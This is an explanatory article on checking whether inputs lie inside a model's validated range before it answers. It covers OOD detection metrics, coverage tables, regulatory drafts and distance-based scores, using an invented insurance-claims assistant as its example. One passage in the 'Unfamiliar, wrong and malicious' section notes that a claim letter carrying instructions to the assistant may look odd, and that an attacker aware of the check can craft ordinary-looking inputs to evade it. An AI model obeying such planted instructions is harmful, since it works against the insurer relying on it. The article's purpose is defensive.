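# Checking whether an input lies inside a model's validated range before it answers

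## What an input range check does

Before a machine-learning model answers, an input range check compares the input with the model's validated range, the set of inputs for which tests have shown that the model performs acceptably. The input is everything the model receives for one answer, including the question and any document, image or measurement that comes with it. When an input falls outside the range, the system can slow down, pass the case to a person for review, or decline to answer.

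Without a range check, a model returns an answer for almost any input. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can only output those two labels, so it will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that it may do so confidently if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, traces research on out-of-distribution detection to the earlier finding that deep networks are often overconfident about images and texts of a kind absent from their training data.

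The model's accuracy figure comes from a test set and holds only for inputs like those in it. Engineers of vehicles and aircraft formalize this limit as an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn against assuming that the safety guarantees still hold once the system leaves that domain.

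An input range check goes by several names. Machine-learning researchers call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where OOD means drawn from a different distribution than some reference set. Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure call the region in which they trust a model its applicability domain. A rarer name for the check is input sample space monitoring. "Input variance control" is not an established term, and "variance" here means departure from the expected range, not the statistical quantity. The US standards institute NIST describes common terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems as nascent. Most OOD papers use the training data as the reference set, but the validation data are a better reference for an input range check because the model's accuracy was measured on them.

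### One claim, from letter to decision

In an invented example, an insurer's assistant reads household claim letters and recommends paying, querying or refusing each one. The insurer validated the assistant on 2,000 claims and now receives 10,000 a month. Of those 10,000, 200 lie outside the validated range, but nobody at the insurer knows in advance which ones.

One of them comes from a woman who runs a bakery below her flat. A pipe burst, and she is claiming for a carpet, two ovens and three weeks of lost takings. All 2,000 validation claims were household claims. Without a range check, the assistant would process her letter much like hundreds of others about a burst pipe, water damage and a sum of money, and could well recommend payment.

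With the check in place, the system first combines the letter, her photographs, the policy record and the question of what to recommend into one input. It then computes a range score, which is higher the less the input resembles the validation data. Finally, it compares the score with a threshold that the insurer chose beforehand using a calibration set of held-out, in-range claims. The check flags input x when s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the range score of x and τ is the threshold.

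If a claim scores below the threshold, the assistant makes a recommendation as usual. The bakery letter scores above it, and the insurer must have decided in advance what the system does then. The system might ask the claimant which premises the policy covers before the assistant recommends anything. It might send the letter to a claims handler for review. Or it might refuse to give a recommendation, in which case the claim stays open and someone in the commercial department picks it up.

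Unlike the range check, an output audit would take place after the assistant had answered. Once the assistant had recommended "pay", a person or a second program would check that recommendation against the letter and the policy.

The two can work in series. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a chain around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with those of the training images. The network ran only after these checks, and a last monitor examined its internal values for signs of error. The network alone made errors on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The full chain caught roughly half of those errors, but it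 also rejected 31% of all the test images even though the network had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

Checks that use a model's inner activations are harder to classify. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, sorts monitors by whether they examine the input, the network's inner activations or its output. Dario and colleagues count any check that uses inner activations as a check on the model's behaviour, not its input. But a language model can process a request internally and stop before it writes anything. The check in *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects unsupported requests at that point, using a score from one of the model's hidden layers. It is still an input range check because it decides before the model answers.

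### Measuring a check

A check sorts the insurer's claims for the month into flagged and unflagged. The usual measures of a check differ in which claims they count and which total they divide by.

| Measure | Definition | In the insurer's month |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of in-range inputs that the check flags | Flagged in-range claims ÷ 9,800 |
| Detection rate | Share of out-of-range inputs that the check flags | Flagged out-of-range claims ÷ 200 |
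| Flag precision | Share of flagged inputs that are out of range | Flagged out-of-range claims ÷ all flagged claims |
| AUROC | Probability that a random out-of-range input scores higher than a random in-range one | Chance that one of the 200 outscores one of the 9,800 |

False alarm rate, detection rate and flag precision all depend on where the insurer sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the 200 out-of-range inputs but also flags more of the 9,800 in-range ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on any one threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it measures how well the check ranks out-of-range inputs above in-range ones. An AUROC of 1 means every out-of-range input ranks above every in-range one, and 0.5 is what random ranking would give on average.

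Papers report AUROC more than any other measure, but it can make a check look better than it is because it ignores how rare out-of-range inputs are. The insurer has 49 in-range claims for each one outside, so even a modest false alarm rate can fill the review queue with ordinary claims and lower flag precision. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes the area under the precision-recall curve, which has flag precision on one axis, as particularly informative for such imbalanced cases. Another common measure is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-range inputs, which is closer to what a claims department would experience.

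### New forms, new kinds and distance

Suppose the 2,000 validation claims all arrived as typed text, and a customer now sends a scan of a handwritten letter about a stolen bicycle. The task and the right answer are the same as for a typed letter, but the form of the input is new. Researchers call this covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the standard definition, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability that each answer is correct given the input, p(y|x), stays the same.

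The bakery letter is typed like all the others, but it is a new kind of case. Image researchers call this semantic shift, usually meaning an object for which the classifier has no label. The term fits insurance only loosely, because "pay", "query" and "refuse" are still possible answers for a bakery. However, different rules now determine which answer is right, and the insurer's tests did not cover those rules.

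Models can often handle inputs that take a new form. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) argues that a detector should accept such inputs when the model still handles them reliably. A check on surface appearance will not do that. When Dario and colleagues moderately blurred their runway images, the network still got 58% of them right, but the image-appearance monitor rejected them all.

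Accepting every new form would be just as wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that classified ordinary test photographs with 93.7% accuracy and brightened the photographs in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks where the photographs stop being "in distribution", and Guérin and colleagues conclude that the boundary is a subjective choice. The insurer is somewhat better placed because its range rests on test results. It can test the assistant on a few hundred scans and include scans in the range if the recommendations are still good.

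Departures also differ in how far they lie from the validated range. A takeaway menu scanned into the claims inbox is far outside it. The bakery letter is nearer, because most of its content could appear in a household claim. Near departures are much harder to catch, as the *SCOPE* experiments show. Li, Wang and colleagues tested several methods on the language model Llama 2 7B, including a standard score that measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of in-range inputs. When the supported task was sentiment analysis and the unsupported text came from an unrelated task, the score reached an AUROC of 0.9991, and catching 95% of the unsupported inputs meant wrongly flagging 0.5% of the supported ones. When they split 77 types of banking request into 38 supported and 39 unsupported types, the AUROC dropped to 0.6713, and catching 95% of the unsupported requests meant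 wrongly flagging 83% of the supported ones. Their own gate reached an AUROC of 0.9582 on the banking split, but it had examples of unsupported requests to learn from.

The same kind of distance score can do even worse on images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the score could separate dogs from those classes. It did so with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them.

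Most out-of-range messages the insurer receives will probably resemble in-range ones, because people write to a claims department about losses, and a business owner's account of a loss reads much like a householder's. If a vendor measured its check's AUROC on takeaway menus, the insurer could infer very little from that figure about how well the check would detect a bakery's claim.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and malicious

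A range score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the model will err or whether someone is attacking the system, though people often confuse these. Three letters to the insurer illustrate the differences.

A falling tree has crushed a customer's beehive. None of the 2,000 validation claims mentioned bees, so the range score is high. The policy covers garden contents, and the assistant correctly recommends payment. Another customer reports a burst pipe in ordinary terms, but it burst two days after the policy lapsed. The assistant misses the date and recommends payment. A third customer claims for a stolen laptop that he never owned. His letter resembles dozens of honest ones. It comes without a receipt, and the assistant rightly recommends a query.

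Of the three letters, the check flags only the beehive letter, which was the only one both honest and correctly handled. The flag was still warranted, because the insurer's tests gave no information about beehives and no one could have known beforehand that the recommendation would be correct.

Guérin and colleagues measured how closely unfamiliarity tracks error by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of OOD images, ran two network designs on every pairing, and used the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every other. In the 18 tests where the OOD images showed unseen classes, the median share of the networks' errors that this detector caught was below 93%. The share was smaller when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones. The exact figures depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar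 images in the tests, but the reason for the gap is general. A network is always wrong about a class it has no label for, and the detector caught all of those errors in the 18 tests. The errors it missed were ordinary mistakes on familiar images, which it accepts by design.

By the same arithmetic, a range check helps the insurer less, because only 2% of its claims are out of range. If the assistant errs on just over 2% of the 9,800 in-range claims, it makes 200 mistakes that even a perfect range check would miss, as many as there are out-of-range claims in the month. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) accordingly finds input monitoring effective where the domain is clearly defined and the model is reliably free of error inside it. The check keeps the validated accuracy figure applicable to the claims that get through, but does not improve that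 figure.

Adversarial attacks, inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, are even harder to classify. In 2022 Guérin and colleagues listed them as one of three kinds of OOD data. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, now treat them as a source of errors inside the distribution, since the attacker keeps the alteration imperceptible to people. The later view is the safer one to assume when planning a range check. The security foundation OWASP includes "anomalous input handling" among the controls against attacks in its *Input threats*. That is reasonable for crude attempts, since a claim letter with a paragraph of instructions to the assistant may well score as odd. But an attacker who knows about the check has good reason to write a letter that looks ordinary. The man with the imaginary laptop did so without trying, and catching him is a job for the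 insurer's fraud investigators.

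## Writing down the validated range

The insurer can't compare a claim with the validated range until someone writes that range down. The description should come from the 2,000 validation claims rather than the assistant's training data, because a model can handle an input badly even if it trained on others of the same kind. The assistant may have trained on thousands of business claims and still apply household rules to a bakery. It may also do well on a kind of letter that its training data lacked, and that kind belongs in the range once tests confirm this. Its results on the training examples are not reliable evidence either, because a model can memorize the answers.

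With a language model, the insurer could not use the training data, because developers train these models on a large part of the public web and disclose little about which documents they used. Comparing inputs with all that text would also exclude almost nothing. The web surely holds many accounts of flooded bakeries, so the bakery letter would count as familiar.

Secrecy about training data also makes test results less reliable. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article about drug manufacturing, Drapeau (2026) points out that users of a purchased model cannot show that their test cases were absent from its training data. If the cases were in that data, a good result might only reflect memorization. The insurer can reduce this risk by testing on letters that arrived after the developer finished training the model.

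The written range also has to name the task and the version of the system. Drapeau argues that a model's success at summarizing old incident reports doesn't show that it can find an incident's root cause from the same reports. Likewise, the insurer's tests cover whether to pay, query or refuse a claim, but not what a repair should cost. If the supplier changes the model, the insurer has to find out whether the old results still hold.

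### The coverage table

The insurer can turn its test results into a description of the range in five steps:

1. List the dimensions of the input that could affect accuracy. For claims, these include the type of loss, language, length, format (typed, scanned or photographed), source (customer, broker or solicitor) and image quality.
2. Divide each dimension into subgroups, such as burst pipes, thefts and storm damage. A subgroup, or a combination of subgroups from several dimensions, forms a cell.
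3. Count the test claims in each cell and the assistant's errors on them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each cell.
5. Compare the bound with a limit chosen before the tests. A cell is "validated" if its bound is within the limit, "weak" if it has test claims but its bound is too high, and "untested" if it has no test claims.

The insurer needs an upper bound because the assistant can get through a small cell without an error by luck. If the true error rate in a cell is p, the chance of no errors in n test claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

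(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the assistant makes no errors, its error rate could still be roughly 10% after 30 claims and 1% after 300. If it makes errors, a larger number replaces the 3: about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four.

Suppose the insurer has set the limit at 5%. Part of its table might look like this, where every letter is typed and in English unless the row says otherwise:

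| Cell | Test claims | Errors | 95% upper bound on error rate | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 600 | 9 | 2.6% | Validated |
| Theft | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | Validated |
| Storm damage | 200 | 4 | 4.5% | Validated |
| Fire | 30 | 0 | 9.5% | Weak |
| Any household loss, letter in Polish | 4 | 0 | 53% | Weak |
| Any household loss, handwritten and scanned | 0 | – | None | Untested |
| Business premises | 0 | – | None | Untested |

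Storm damage is validated and fire is not, even though the assistant made four mistakes on storm claims and none on fire claims. With only 30 fire claims, the insurer cannot rule out an error rate of 9%. It would need at least 59 fire claims without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate below 5%.

Weak cells lie outside the validated range, as untested cells do, but the check can miss claims that fall in them. The 30 fire claims are among the 2,000 validation claims, so if they stay in the reference set, a new fire claim will resemble them and get a low range score. The insurer should either remove those 30 claims from the reference set or add a rule that flags every fire claim.

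The bounds also depend on how the insurer chose and labelled the test claims. The formula assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims that will arrive in that cell. If all 300 theft claims came from one city after one wave of burglaries, they support a much weaker conclusion about thefts elsewhere. The formula also assumes that the insurer's answers are correct. If claims handlers mislabelled 2% of the test claims, the insurer cannot use those labels to establish an error rate of 1%.

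Testing many cells also raises the chance that some will pass by luck. A cell with a true error rate of exactly 5% has almost a 5% chance of getting through 59 test claims without an error, so an insurer with twenty such cells would expect to validate about one of them. Retesting a failed cell until it passes makes such mistakes more likely. The insurer can reduce this risk by using a 99% bound, which raises the minimum from 59 clean claims to 90.

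### Gaps between and beyond the listed dimensions

A list of ranges, one for each dimension, doesn't show which combinations were tested. Suppose the validation claims include 300 thefts and several hundred letters of more than five pages, but all the theft letters were short. A ten-page letter about a theft is within the ranges for both type of loss and length, although nobody has tested the assistant on a long theft letter. This could matter because a long inventory of stolen goods gives the assistant more items to check against the policy's limits.

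The insurer cannot solve this by making a cell for every combination. With eight types of loss and three subgroups in each of the other five dimensions, there are 8 × 3⁵ = 1,944 combinations, nearly as many as there are test claims. Validating them all at 59 clean claims each would take almost 115,000 claims, close to a year's intake.

Testing every pair of subgroups together requires fewer claims. Type of loss and any one other dimension make 24 pairs, so the insurer would need at least 24 × 59 = 1,416 clean claims, provided it could spread them evenly across all six dimensions at once. Real claims don't arrive so evenly. Even a complete set of pairs would miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a theft letter that is long and badly scanned. The insurer has to rely on its claims handlers to suggest which larger combinations to test separately.

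A dimension that nobody listed is harder to notice, because the table has no empty cell for it. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of incidents in drug factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. The reviewers didn't notice that one site never received a rating above "medium" until they sorted several months of ratings by site.

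The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile", and without them it gave low or medium ratings to some incidents that deserved a high one. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it illustrates how people can use a tool outside its tested range without seeing any single input that looks strange.

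The insurer's beehive letter shows a similar gap. It belongs in the storm-damage cell, which has 200 test claims and counts as validated, but none of those claims involved bees. The insurer could add "kind of property" as a dimension, but it could go on adding dimensions forever. It can look for the important ones by sorting the assistant's test errors by every field on record, including postcode, month and branch. For differences nobody thinks of, it needs a range score that compares the whole letter with the validation claims.

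### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have required a written range for longer than most users of machine learning have. In 2004 the members of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, agreed on five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties or effects from its structure. Regulators can use such predictions to assess a substance's hazards. One principle requires "a defined domain of applicability". The others call for a defined endpoint (the effect that the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, measures of fit and predictive power, and an explanation of the mechanism where possible.

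The principle does not specify a method, and chemists have not settled on one. The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each chemical property among the known compounds, and accepts a new compound if all its values fall within those ranges. Like any list of ranges, it can accept a molecule whose weight and solubility in fat are each ordinary but occur in a combination that none of the known compounds shared. Other methods measure how far the new compound lies from the known ones.

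Chemists usually draw a structure-activity model's domain around its training compounds. They can do this because the training set is often small enough for a regulator to inspect each compound. The domain only marks where the model had training data, so the developer still has to show that predictions inside it are accurate. Under the OECD principles, developers should therefore provide evidence of predictive power as well as a domain.

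### The EU's draft rules for drug factories

The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing describe most of the work needed to write a coverage table. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on them in July 2025. PIC/S's *Annex 22* calls the range an "input sample space" and asks manufacturers to describe the data a model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". An expert in the manufacturing process must take responsibility for the description, and the manufacturer must approve it before acceptance testing begins.

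Manufacturers then divide this space into subgroups where applicable. The draft's examples include the type and severity of defects, the equipment and the geographical site, the last of which Bhandari's client had overlooked. The test data must represent the whole space and include every subgroup, with enough cases in each to calculate the results with "adequate statistical confidence". PIC/S gives no number, so a manufacturer must choose an error limit and work out how many cases it needs. The limit may differ between subgroups, but the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

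The draft also requires manufacturers to keep test data away from the people who develop the model. It suggests, for example, collecting the data only after training has ended, as the insurer can do with its letters. The terms can be confusing, because PIC/S uses "test data" for the cases used to measure performance and "validation dataset" for the cases developers use to tune the model. The validated range should come from the cases used to measure performance, whatever they are called.

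The draft lets manufacturers group cases by the model's decision, such as "accept" or "reject", but an input range check cannot use these subgroups because it runs before the model answers. The grouping is still sensible in testing, because a model may be reliable when it accepts products and poor when it rejects them. The insurer should likewise count errors on refusals separately.

PIC/S asks manufacturers to monitor "regularly" whether the inputs to a model in operation are still within the sample space, and to define measures of drift. This wording does not clearly require a check on every input before the model answers. A manufacturer that reviewed its inputs once a month might comply, even though the model would already have answered any out-of-range inputs the review found.

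The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows their use in other applications if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

This exclusion is now in doubt. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and at a meeting in February 2026 industry associations asked for a way to allow language models in critical uses (EMA, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, told Bioprocess Online (2026) that the feedback favoured rules based on risk and use over rules based on the type of technology.

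EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on guardrails, the controls that might make language models acceptable. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency was still considering the consultation results. Its questions to experts included how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain a model's mistakes, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to models even with guardrails and human oversight.

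Supporters of a risk-based approach can argue that the same language model may be harmless in one task and dangerous in another, so banning a whole type of technology is too crude. But an input range check would not by itself remove the reasons for caution. Drapeau, who doubts that the ban will survive, lists several ways the draft's controls do not fit language models. Besides the problem of secret training data, a manufacturer may be unable to stop its supplier from changing the model, and the probability a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true. He would have companies qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of these changes.

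No final version of the annex has appeared. A Pharmaceutical Online column dated 4 November 2026 still describes it as a consultation draft. The agency had hoped it would be published by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the plan.

### A disputed DNA sample

Forensic laboratories have had to argue in court over where a validated range ends. A swab from a gun often carries DNA from several people. Software such as STRmix estimates how much more probable the mixed DNA profile is if a suspect contributed to it than if he did not. This estimate gets harder to make as the number of contributors rises and as the smallest contributor's share falls, so any description of the validated range should include both.

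The 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reviewed the evidence for such programs. It found that published studies supported their use on mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the sample contained the minimum amount of DNA that the method required. PCAST called for further testing on more complex mixtures.

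*United States v. Gissantaner*, a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, concerned a DNA sample below that 20% limit. Prosecutors in Michigan had charged Daniel Gissantaner with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The state police laboratory treated the DNA on the gun as a mixture from three people, and STRmix attributed about 7% of it to the contributor whose profile matched his. The software calculated that the DNA evidence was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed than if he had not.

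The defence argued that nobody had adequately shown the software to be reliable for a sample with so small a minor contributor. That contributor's share was about a third of the minimum PCAST considered well supported. The trial judge excluded the evidence in 2019.

The government appealed, and the Sixth Circuit ruled the evidence admissible. The court cited the software's testing, peer review and wide use in forensic laboratories. It also cited a study in which STRmix excluded about 99% of people known not to have contributed to a mixture.

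The government reasonably replied that PCAST's 20% limit described what published studies had covered by 2016, and that the software does not suddenly fail below it. A validated range can grow as tests accumulate, and *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright and colleagues, 2018) had since pooled results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures with three to six contributors and a wide range of shares.

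But the pooled results also support part of the defence's case, because the software separated contributors from non-contributors less well when the person being tested for had left little DNA. An average across easy and hard mixtures does not give the error rate for the hard ones. To place the Gissantaner sample in a coverage table, one would want to know how many three-person mixtures with a minor share of about 7% and a similar amount of DNA the laboratory had tested, and how often the software was wrong about them. While the court had to decide whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear the evidence, a laboratory deciding whether to report a result could reasonably set a stricter limit.

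The case also shows that an input's position in the range may be uncertain. Nobody knew how many people had touched the gun, so the analyst had to estimate the number of contributors before running the software. The 7% share was the software's own estimate. A laboratory with a minimum share in its written range may therefore be unable to apply that limit until the model has run. The insurer can identify a letter's language at a glance, but it may have to look up the policy to tell whether a damaged oven belonged to a household or a business.

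### Input data in the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy for which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. A coverage table would serve this purpose well, although the Act does not require one.

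Article 26(4) requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Data can be representative as a whole and still include a few inputs that the system cannot handle. Neither provision expressly requires a deployer to compare each input with the tested range before the system answers.

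These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU amended the Act shortly beforehand. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

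The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside both groups. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of household claims. The insurer can still require input specifications in its contract with the supplier. But the supplier of a general-purpose language model is unlikely to have tested it on household claims under this insurer's policies, so the insurer will have to compile the coverage table itself.

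## Scoring one input against the validation data

A coverage table helps with a new claim only if the insurer can tell which cell the claim belongs in. For differences that no field records, such as the beehive, the insurer needs a range score.

Most range scores treat an input as a list of numbers, called features. Some features, such as the amount claimed and the number of items, come directly from the claim. For the letter, the insurer can use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Letters with similar content get similar embeddings. The reference set consists of the validation claims in cells marked "validated".

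### Range rules

The cheapest check is a set of rules. The insurer could flag any claim on a commercial policy, any letter in a language other than English, and any claim with a feature outside the limits of the reference set:

flag x if xⱼ < minⱼ or xⱼ > maxⱼ for any feature j

These rules need only two numbers per feature, and a claims handler can easily see why a claim failed one, but they miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the insurer standardizes the amount claimed and the number of items, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two features correlate at 0.9, because people who lose more things usually claim more money. Both range from about −3 to 3 in the reference set.

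One new claim lies at (2, 2), a large sum for many items, and another lies at (2, −2), the same sum for very few items. Both pass every rule that checks a single feature, but no validation claim resembles the one at (2, −2).

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) tested range rules and several other scores on two five-feature models that predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living organisms. The 378 training compounds and 95 test compounds came from a random split of the same 473, so a good score should flag few of the test compounds. Range rules flagged none of them, but they also flagged at most two of 108 compounds from a different source, which were much less similar to the training data according to other scores.

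### Why the convex hull fails

A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every reference point. In two dimensions it looks like a rubber band stretched around the points, and the claim at (2, −2) would fall outside it. With many features, though, almost every ordinary input also falls outside the hull.

A point lies outside the hull if there is any direction in which it is more extreme than all the reference points. With a hundred features there are so many directions that a new point nearly always stands out in one of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost surely fall inside the hull only if the number of reference points N satisfies

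N > 2^(d/2) / d

As a rough guide, 2,000 claims would stop being enough at about 32 features, and 100 features would take some 11 trillion claims.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues computed embeddings for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and checked how many test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. When they used 10 of the embedding's 512 numbers, 90% did. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. A hull test on those 30 numbers would flag 99% of ordinary photographs. Since networks classify such photographs well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor sign of whether a model will fail.

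With few reference cases, the hull is unreliable even with five features. In Sahigara and colleagues' comparison, it flagged 22 of the 95 test compounds with one model and 16 with the other. With the first model, the flagged compounds had slightly smaller prediction errors than the accepted ones. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if there are more features than reference cases, a new point will almost never lie in the hull.

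### Mahalanobis distance and leverage

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the reference set, taking correlations into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the reference claims and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardized features a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to

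D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

At (2, 2), D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so D is about 2.1. At (2, −2), D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. Both claims are the same straight-line distance from the centre. But if the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 12% of in-range claims lie further out than the first by Mahalanobis distance, and practically none lie further out than the second.

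Chemists often use a close relative called leverage for models fitted by regression:

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

X has a row for each of the n cases used to fit the model and a column for each of its p parameters. The average leverage of those cases is p/n, and the usual warning level is 3p/n. If the insurer fitted a regression with a constant and the two features to 2,000 claims, p would be 3 and the warning level would be 0.0045. The claim at (2, 2) would have a leverage of 0.0026 and pass, while the claim at (2, −2) would have a leverage of about 0.04 and fail. Leverage applies only to regression models, so the insurer would need Mahalanobis distance for its assistant.

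Both scores need enough cases to estimate how the features vary together. With d features, Σ has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for two features and nearly 300,000 for an embedding of 768 numbers. The insurer can't estimate that many well from 2,000 claims. The errors do the most harm in directions where the claims hardly vary, because the formula divides by the variance there. A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix and so moves the score towards ordinary distance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that more shrinkage raised AUROC in most of the settings tested, by up to 0.08.

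Using a single mean and covariance also treats the reference data as one oval cloud. Household claims more likely form several clouds, such as one for burst pipes and another for thefts. A claim halfway between those two could score low while resembling neither. The standard version for classifiers, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, fits a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

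*MahaVar* (2026) describes two later refinements. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares the distance to each class with the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the reference data, and is meant to help detect inputs that differ only slightly from that data. The other refinement scales every embedding to the same length before computing the distance. According to *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), this brings the features closer to the bell-shaped distribution that the formula assumes.

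### Distance to the nearest validation cases

The insurer can avoid assumptions about shape by measuring the distance from a new claim to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

A claim between the burst-pipe and theft clusters now scores high, because few reference claims lie near it. With k = 1, one stray fire claim left in the reference set could make new fire claims look familiar, while k = 10 would require ten such claims nearby. Some researchers use the average distance to the k nearest cases instead of the distance to the kth.

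The system has to store every reference case and search through them for each new input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes this as a practical limitation, because no fixed-size summary can replace the stored data. The limitation matters for a reference set of millions of images, but the storage and search time are negligible for 2,000 claims.

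Sparse parts of the range are harder to handle. If the insurer has validated 600 burst-pipe claims and 200 storm claims, an ordinary storm claim may lie further from its neighbours than a burst-pipe claim does. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013) addressed this in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* by giving each training compound its own threshold.

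In the 2012 comparison, nearest-neighbour scores identified bad predictions better than distance from the centre did for at least one of the two models. Mahalanobis distance from the centre flagged 6 of the 95 test compounds, and the model predicted those 6 more accurately than the rest. Sahigara and colleagues also averaged the Mahalanobis distances to the five nearest training compounds. This flagged 6 compounds too, but their errors were much larger than those of the rest. With the other model, the averaged distance flagged only 2 compounds, whose errors were slightly smaller than average, so the advantage is far from certain.

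### Density and likelihood

A density model estimates p(x), which is high where reference data are common and low where they are rare. The range score is then −log p(x). With a handful of features, the insurer could place a small bell curve K on each reference claim and take the average:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

This method finds empty regions inside the data cloud as well as beyond it, but the number of cases it needs grows steeply with the number of features. In the chemistry comparison, it flagged 29 of the 95 test compounds, more than any other method. The model was somewhat more accurate on the remaining compounds, but rejecting almost a third of ordinary inputs is a major drawback.

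Deep generative models can estimate densities for images with thousands of features, and researchers hoped that unfamiliar images would get low likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this can fail in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, and found that it did not assign low likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

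Glow assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to held-out photographs of the kind it had trained on. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect in two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers gave the photographs a lower likelihood than the house numbers.

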